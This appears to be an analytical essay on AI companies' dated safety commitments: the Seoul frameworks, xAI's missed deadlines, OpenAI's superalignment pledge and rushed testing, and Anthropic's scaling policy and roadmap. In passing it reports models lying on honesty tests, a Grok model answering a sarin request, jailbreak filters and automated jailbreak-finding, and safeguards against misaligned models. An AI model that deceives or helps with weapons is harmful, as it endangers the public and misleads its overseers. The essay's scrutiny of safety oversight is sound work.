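The most complete delivery came from sponsors seeking FDA approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval, and for 10 of the 101 trials it didn't cover. Many of those 101 trials took place before the registry was in common use, which exaggerates the contrast. But a company that needs the regulator's permission to sell its product has an incentive to file its results, which a university with a finished study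 lacks.

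## Promises by AI companies due at a summit, by a set date or at a model's release

AI companies rarely need a regulator's permission to release a model, so they lack the incentive that made drug companies file their trial results. They set most of their own safety dates, and their record looks more like that of the companies that set emissions targets. About six in ten of the companies that promised a safety framework for the 2025 Paris summit have published one. Outside reviewers have found that most of these frameworks commit the companies to very little.

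### The Seoul promise

The sixteen companies that signed at Seoul in May 2024 had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Four others joined later, but the original sixteen are the fairer test because the UK government was still adding names to its official list on 7 February. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published, and Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a stored copy of a later version of that list, gives several of the publication dates. NAVER (2024) announced its framework less than a month after Seoul.

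| Company | First framework | Against the date of 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published before the promise |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Published before the promise |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Published before the promise |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Almost eight months early |
| Magic (joined later) | July 2024 | Early |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | One week early |
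| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Four days early |
| Cohere | February 2025 | In time for the summit |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Two days early |
| Amazon | About 10 February 2025 | As the summit opened |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version on 20 August 2025 | Final version 191 days late |
| NVIDIA (joined later) | By March 2025 | Close to the summit |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | Partly delivered |
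| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | Not delivered |
| 01.AI, Minimax (joined later) | None by December 2025 | Not delivered |

Nine of the original sixteen companies had finished a framework by the summit. Three of those nine had nothing new to write, because under the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, only developers that hadn't already published a framework were expected to produce one. Of the thirteen that still had work to do, six (46%) finished on time.

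The date clearly affected when companies published. After Naver, none of the original signatories released a first framework for 33 weeks. Then Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all did so within about eight days, and xAI released its draft. If those seven documents had come out evenly over the 265 days between the promise and the summit, the last eight days would have produced

7 × 8 / 265 ≈ 0.2

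documents instead of six. That doesn't prove that the date sped anything up. A company with a finished framework in November had a reason to hold it back until ministers and reporters were paying attention, in which case the summit delayed publication. It seems more likely that most of them were still writing, but the dates alone can't show it.

Progress then stopped, as it had on European websites after the privacy law took effect. METR counted twelve frameworks in both March and December 2025, and none of the companies without one in March had published one by December. The Seoul text set no later deadline. The missing frameworks matter more at Mistral and Zhipu, which were still building and releasing large models, than at Inflection AI, which had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed and so had little frontier work left to assess.

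### What the frameworks contained

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later noticed xAI's missed deadline, graded the signatories nine days after the summit opened. It judged that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Counting published documents, including xAI's draft, would have given credit to ten companies instead of six. Meta had published a week early but still failed on content.

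The Seoul text calls for much more than a document. According to the UK government, each company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. A framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise, because the text also allows companies to define thresholds by estimated risk or by the safeguards in place. Leaving out the conditions for halting development is harder to excuse. In March 2025, METR found such conditions in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

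Companies also disagreed about what they had been asked to do. At the Paris summit, Sara Hooker, Cohere's vice president of research, said the company's response focused on privacy, security and multilingual data, while others focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained that much of the language was like "we may decide", which gives a government little to rely on.

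At the end of the year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They chose a deliberately demanding standard and expected low scores from a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more without devising new practices.

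These scores are only weak evidence that the rush before the summit produced worse frameworks. The three frameworks that predate Seoul average 29%, while the five that companies finished in the week or so before the summit average about 18%. But Naver and Magic published more than six months early and scored 10% and 11%, and Google DeepMind, whose framework predates Seoul, scored 20%, below Meta and G42. Resources and later revisions probably matter more than the rush did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all rewritten their frameworks by the time of the scoring. With so few companies, haste could still have had a small effect. Most of the scoring team worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework.

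Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, so a careless company that promises a lot would score better than a careful one that publishes little. Still, the text is what the companies owed by the deadline. The study found that all twelve texts were weak at stating how much risk the company would accept, using words like "severe" instead of anything measurable. Most left the company free to decide what to do at important moments, for example by saying that it "may consider" a pause.

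A promise to publish a document by a set date also doesn't stop a company from changing it later. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all met the Paris date, but by July 2026, according to Axios, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index thought that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

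### xAI under three kinds of date

xAI's record is unusually useful because the same company owed roughly the same document three times, under dates that different people had set.

| What was due, and when | Who set the date | Who checked | What a miss could bring | What xAI delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, 10 February 2025 | The signatories and two governments at Seoul | A watchdog group | Bad grades | A draft |
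| An updated version, 10 May 2025 | xAI | The same watchdog group | Bad press | Nothing until 20 August, 102 days late |
| A framework that meets California's law, 1 January 2026 | California | The state's Attorney General | A fine | A version dated 30 December 2025 |

xAI's eight-page draft was thin and applied only to future models "not currently in development", as TechCrunch noted in a report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. But it did include example limits for results on several tests, which the August version left out.

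In between, in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, its strongest model so far. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 scored above the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. xAI may have removed the limits because its own model had exceeded them, or, as AI Lab Watch suggests, because it no longer thought those tests could show a model to be harmless. The draft was also unclear about whether the limits applied before or after safeguards.

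Because xAI missed the date, it released Grok 4, a powerful model, without a finished policy. AI Lab Watch says that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. Even after xAI published its framework and described its protections, the model answered a plain request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin. It had stopped doing so by the time AI Lab Watch published its criticism.

The August framework did keep one limit that outsiders could check, its rule that a model must lie less than half the time. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, a week after publishing the rule. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project and is not a neutral observer, but the numbers are simple. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably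 a greater risk in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version, borrows the Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk. Among the sentences it keeps from August are some that AI Lab Watch had attacked, including the honesty limit and the claim that xAI's security would stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a government. AI Lab Watch had called that claim not credible, noting that Musk himself had said an engineer walked off with the company's entire code.

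Six months later xAI rewrote the document much more thoroughly. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, 33 days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its duties for new models, and it follows the vocabulary of the EU code of practice. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also adds manipulation to the risks it covers and names the security standards it follows. But the sections on assessing and accepting risk no longer set any numeric limits, such as the one on lying or an earlier rule that models answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The limit on lying was a poor measure of danger, but it let outsiders catch xAI breaking its own rule, which they would struggle to do when the test is whether xAI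 judges the risks acceptable.

xAI missed its own date but met California's, and the simplest explanation is that the law required it to meet the second. But by December xAI also had its August text to edit and had faced months of public criticism over the first delay. California's law bound its competitors from the same day, so complying did not put xAI at a disadvantage. The difference could also be luck, since only one missed date and one met date from a single company are being compared.

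In August 2025 xAI wrote that it planned to add further limits tied to other tests, without saying when. It repeated the sentence in December, and the June version drops even the old limits. This undated promise did worse than either of the dated ones, while the elements that the law required appeared on time. The comparison lends a little support to the view that a legal deadline gets companies to produce what the law specifies but lets them decide the rest.

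### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a far more ambitious deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment*, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike announced a team that would try by July 2027 to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said that over those four years it would dedicate to the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, in July 2023. It acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed.

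The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it and moved its work to other research teams. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

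The research goal had a date, but the computing power had no schedule. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get a fifth of the total every year, a twentieth every year, or some other split. A company could be far behind on such a promise for three years and still say that the bulk was coming in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount at its level in July 2023. Suppose that OpenAI's total computing power triples each year. The promised amount is then worth this share of the total by July 2026:

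20% / 3³ ≈ 0.7%

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the amount promised would have become a negligible share of the company's effort, though it sounded like a fifth.

OpenAI hasn't missed its deadline, because the four years don't end until July 2027. But the team responsible for the result no longer exists, and OpenAI hasn't named another group to deliver it by then. The pledge resembles the climate targets that companies stopped mentioning, except that departing staff drew attention to it. Quarterly figures for the team's computing power would have shown the shortfall within months. Leike's complaint could then have reached OpenAI's board or the public while a response could still help the team.

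### When the launch is the firmer date

Many safety promises have no date of their own and fall due when a company releases a model. Executives often choose the launch date first, with competitors, customers and publicity in mind, although in principle the company can't launch until the safety tests are complete. The launch then becomes a hard deadline for the testers, who have to fit their work into the time left, but the company can still launch without finishing the tests it promised.

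OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eight days before it signed the commitments at Seoul. That July, the *Washington Post* reported staff accounts that leaders had set the launch date and sent out party invitations before safety tests began. According to the report, the team responsible for catastrophic risks squeezed its work into a single week. One person told the paper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

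In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to test its models, when they had once had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

That defence could be partly right, because automated tests run quickly and a team that has tested five models needs less time for the sixth. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the work. In a one-week test, people can repeat the old checks faster, but they have little time to discover a problem they didn't know to look for. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in the frameworks, where none of the twelve companies committed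 to a process for finding unfamiliar kinds of risk and none scored above 10% on that criterion.

Companies have also launched models on time and published the safety report later, although they usually publish it on launch day. Four cases from 2025 show how the timing has varied.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
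| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

A company that publishes its report late may still have tested the model on time and been slow to write up the results. Either way, outsiders can't object before people are using the model. The Seoul text calls for companies to report publicly on what their models can do but sets no deadline, so a three-week delay is more clearly a break with custom than a breach of the promise. xAI's case is worse because, as Stelling and colleagues note, the company released Grok 4 without a report after saying in its own framework that it would share such results.

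Each company can decide what counts as a release. Google told TechCrunch that the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so needed no separate report. xAI similarly said that its honesty limit didn't cover a coding model. These explanations may all be sincere, but they each move the due date without changing the launch.

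The question came up again on 12 February 2026, when Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model. If so, the public had access to a new frontier model for seven days before any report on it appeared. Google's statement about further tests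 suggests that it did some of the safety work on time, but nobody outside Google could see what the tests covered.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The sharpest disagreement about a promise due at release concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, requires such systems to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before they are deployed". The safeguards were therefore due at launch, and the dispute is over which ones the framework required.

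Gallagher argues that the classification required safeguards against both criminals who might use the model and misalignment, meaning the model itself acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the standard in its framework.

OpenAI replies that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require misalignment safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also work on its own over long periods. The distinction is sensible, because a model that can find a security hole but loses track of its task after an hour is a smaller threat by itself than one that can plan and carry out an attack over several days. OpenAI had also given the model the High rating, which a company determined to avoid all extra duties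 might not have done.

But OpenAI also says that it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On its reading, the safeguards aren't due until it can show that a model has this ability, so they may never come due. A more cautious reading would treat the ability as present until tests rule it out. Two critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

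As Gallagher notes, no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released, so OpenAI interpreted its own rule while its own release depended on the answer. California's law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it leaves disputes until after release, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. If OpenAI was right that its text was unclear, its narrower reading would have been much easier to believe had it been published earlier, say in October, before OpenAI had a model to release under it.

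### Waiting periods

The promises described so far set a deadline for safety work, or tried to. A waiting period instead sets the earliest date on which a company may launch, which reduces what it gains by rushing. If a safety evaluation takes three weeks, a company that skips it can launch three weeks sooner and avoid losing sales to the delay. If the company has to wait three weeks anyway, skipping the evaluation saves only the testers' time. A waiting period therefore removes much of the pressure that OpenAI's staff described, although the company could still let those weeks pass without running any tests.

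Anthropic adopted two such waits in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Separately, it has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, with no set date.

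The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. Part of the reason may be that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Amodei's announcement. Competitors are also free to keep training.

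Two or three days is a very small gain if the purpose is to give the world more time. That figure is much less useful for judging the delay against its stated purpose. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to close a route by which someone could steal the next model, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. The delay gains little beyond those two or three days if they only do work they would have done alongside the training. In early December 2026 it was too soon to tell which had happened.

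The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic less than it sounds. If a new frontier model is ready every 90 days, researchers go without the newest model for 14 of those days, about 16% of the time, but they still have the previous one. They lose only the newest model's advantage over the previous one for those two weeks. That advantage grows if each model speeds up research much more than the last, so the wait would slow the company most when slowing down mattered most.

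Outsiders can see whether a company has launched a product early, but not when its researchers began to use a model or when a training run started. Both of Anthropic's waits concern these internal steps, and the company set the waits itself and can shorten them. In the same essay, Amodei outlined legislation for all frontier developers that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying alone, and a developer that observed it would not give its rivals a head start because they would have to wait too.

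## Anthropic's capability triggers and its dated safety goals

Under the policy it adopted in September 2023, Anthropic had to add safeguards when a model reached a stated capability. Since February 2026 it has also set itself goals with calendar dates, and it publishes a log of the results. By early December 2026 it had closed seven of its twelve dated goals, five of them on time or within a day of the deadline. It kept fewer of its older promises, mostly those it could keep without giving up much. But Anthropic chose the dated goals to be achievable and judged for itself whether it had met them.

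### Safeguards that fell due with an ability

The 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model could, for instance, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back the release if a model reached that point before the safeguards were ready.

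The policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

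Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because it couldn't tell whether the model had passed the threshold. Nine months later it still had no strong evidence that the risk was high. In announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

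The Carnegie Endowment suggested a buffer that would require safeguards when a model nears an ability, but this also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review of the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that it couldn't yet predict abilities well enough to be confident about a margin.

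The policy also contained one ordinary deadline. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished a round three days late. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, given what happened to American drug reviewers in the last weeks before a deadline, but it also meant that Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

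### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the 2026 rewrite, and that February he gave an unusually detailed insider's account of how the triggers had worked. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, so he was partly criticising his own design. That makes his criticisms more persuasive than his praise for the replacement.

He thinks the trigger worked best against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. Anthropic built classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological or chemical weapons. These are separate AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Researchers worked on them largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

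He attributes much of the benefit to coordination. Engineers had to run the filters in live products without making those products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partner companies that offer the models to run the same filters. These people had different managers and different views of what was dangerous, but they could all see from the public promise what the company had decided.

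Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it deserved so much effort. Other companies have since installed similar filters for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, but if they had their own reasons, Anthropic might have built its filters even without the policy.

Karnofsky's verdict on security is mixed. The trigger led the company to expand its security work and focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that stealing such a large file would take a long time. He considers that a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack. That would resemble the choice of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who moved his hours to the task that earned a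 bonus.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others set a lower bar, which he thinks the company probably met even without the new limits on data. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic therefore had to make its security promise easier to meet it on time.

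Staff generally understood the next level up to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and the leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it that quickly without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research institute RAND had described its strictest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the trigger came late.

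He also felt enormous pressure to judge that models fell short of the next thresholds, because judging otherwise would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it.

Such pressure doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose that treating a dangerous model as safe would cost 10, and that the safeguards cost c. A company that puts the chance of danger at p should apply the safeguards if

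10 × p > c

If the safeguards cost 2, a chance just above 20% is enough to justify them. If they involve a long pause that costs 9, the chance must exceed 90%. Suppose the tests are ambiguous and the company puts the chance at 50% in both cases. On the same evidence, it would adopt the cheaper safeguards but not the long pause. If the policy makes the pause automatic once the company declares a threshold crossed, the company can carry on only by deciding that the model hasn't crossed it.

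Anthropic's behaviour over ASL-3 fits the first case, but the evidence for the second is weaker. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". But crossing it would have required a written argument about the model's risks, not a long pause, and Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway. Two weeks later it removed the lower threshold from its policy.

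Karnofsky concluded that a public target works best if it is ambitious but achievable, and the company can be confident that it will still be worth reaching later. He suggests that a runner in a 5K gets a better time by chasing a personal record than a world record. The old safeguards came from asking what would make the risk low, and the answer could be far beyond what any company could do alone.

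A missed target would bring embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He thinks these consequences are a strong incentive, though weaker than the threat of having to stop training. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, such penalties could make a team act sooner. Outsiders can't see whether a missed safety goal has ever affected anyone's review.

### The dispute over promises a company can rewrite

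On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in the third version of the policy. It kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against state-backed theft into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took this to mean that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He thinks it was better to admit the change early than to break the promise quietly at a release. But people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company, and he expects the reversal to make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments.

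Anthropic says in its defence that the policy had always allowed revisions. Critics reply that its staff described it differently. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

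Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, so it took a year of work, and it seems Anthropic could not revise its promise to pause at will. It made smaller changes much more easily, as the footnote on insiders shows, and had revised the new policy four times by 8 July 2026. One revision clarified that the threshold for automated research referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity.

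Anthropic probably built better filters because of a promise it could rewrite, so the critics go too far if they mean that such promises never affect anything. Their point about the pause is stronger. The promise to pause mattered only if Anthropic would keep it when doing so became expensive, and the company dropped it before then. Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, partly because of the escape clause, so they worried less than others about losing the promise. They preferred an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow, but they also expected the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

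Anthropic dropped another of its 2023 promises with less notice. It had committed to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Hubinger had cited a version of this promise in the same exchange as evidence that the company would have conditions for stopping. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the policy contained no full definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson told a journalist that the 2023 text was outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. The journalist pointed out that Anthropic had also originally promised tests for early warning signs, and that the change was missing from its main list of policy versions, though it did appear in a marked-up copy linked from that list.

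Anthropic could also have argued that the promise wasn't strictly due, since it had never determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Either way, this counts as a revised commitment, because the company changed the wording before the trigger was met. In February 2026 Anthropic described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined".

### The twelve dated goals

Anthropic replaced the higher triggers with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which began with eight goals dated from April 2026 to July 2027. It added two goals in April and two more in October. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will act as a "forcing function", a public goal that makes an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise put off. The company says the goals are not hard commitments, and missing one has no set consequence beyond reflecting badly on the company. It removes sensitive details from the public version but shares the full one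 with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account.

The table draws on the log and on Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive that preserves the goals' original wording. The last column shows the four outcomes used for other commitments, with "open" for goals that aren't due yet.

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Result by early December 2026 | Outcome |
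|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two begun, recorded on 2 April | In substance |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March | In form |
| Study an extremely secure research environment (added 2 April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | Marked complete on 30 September | Revised |
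| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific model (added 2 April) | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Marked complete on 30 September | In substance |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Marked complete by 8 July | In form |
| Check training against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet | Revised |
| Outperform outside hackers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October | In substance |
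| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Not due | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Not due | Open |
| Make most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Not due | Open |
| Propose rules for embedded evaluators (added 19 October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Not due | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI (added 19 October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Not due | Open |

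Anthropic delivered three of the seven closed goals in substance and two in form, and revised the other two. None lapsed. Some of these classifications were close calls, and the count relies largely on Anthropic's own descriptions. A more generous reader could count five goals as delivered in substance by including the two delivered in form.

The data-retention report is one of those close calls. Many customers want Anthropic to delete their data immediately, which makes it harder to spot misuse that only shows across many conversations. The company finished its report on this problem three days early and gave itself six weeks to set a further goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, within the six weeks, it announced that it wouldn't, saying that it had a major data-retention project under way but that a public date wouldn't help because other internal processes would keep the work moving.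 The report had substance if the project has changed how long Anthropic keeps risky data, but the log records no such change.

The policy proposals were out by 10 June, three weeks early, when Constantin (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, although the log entry for 8 July makes them look a week late. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the proposals that it was more confident about some parts than others. The goal called for ambitious proposals, and asking governments to take the power to block the company's own products is ambitious, but the proposals won't lower any risk until lawmakers act on them.

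The goal also mentioned advocating for such proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already are. That criticism concerns the bill, not the June document, but if Hashim is right, Anthropic met the goal's date with stronger proposals than it later promoted.

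### The two goals that changed

The security study was meant to describe what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme precautions, such as isolated networks and strict physical controls. The first phase, an inventory of what the company would need with rough costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by 138 days, to 30 September. It said it wanted to use the staff and resources for its broader list of security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies should be free to drop one safety task for a better one. He had complained that the old trigger kept the company from such dull improvements.

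Outsiders can't check whether the trade was worthwhile. Anthropic doesn't publish its full list of improvements, and it has kept the July 2027 date for that goal. In May it said that early discussions had left it sceptical about isolated networks in the next year or two. By October it had finished the study and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. The study seems to have been useful, which counts somewhat against delaying it. The company went beyond the inventory by building test environments, but it did little on physical security, saying it had put other work first.

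The other revised goal concerns Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the public text up to date, check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, and test its models' behaviour thoroughly. In July it changed the 90-day deadline for updating the public text. The 90 days would now run from the use of a model trained on a new version, instead of from the internal update. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later.

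Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its target date of 1 October. It had kept the constitution current and included evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in all its recent safety reports. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped running the check on training data routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews were missing.

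Dropping a check that finds nothing new can be good management. However, the goal only covered violations that Claude could detect, so an empty result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A failed inspection would also be more worrying in a later, more capable model than in the ones Anthropic sampled. This case doesn't fit neatly into the four outcomes, because the company delivered much of the work, softened one part before the deadline and withdrew the rest after it.

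The goal also shows how hard it is to tell in advance which targets are achievable. In February Anthropic was highly confident about the parts of its behaviour tests that didn't depend on interpretability, and only moderately confident about the parts that did. It used interpretability as planned but fell short on testing with misaligned models.

### Finishing early and finishing on the day

Anthropic had only moderate confidence in its jailbreak goal too, yet finished it 87 days early. It pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and it wanted an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submissions from April to September 2026, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters:

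8 × 3 = 24 comparisons

The system won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

The result is impressive, even though the 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions and so aren't independent. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the log describes only the biological test. Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself, and as of October it had not published the detailed account it planned. It is hard to credit the deadline for the early finish, since it was still almost three months away. AI models improved greatly during 2026, and a system built on them would have improved too.

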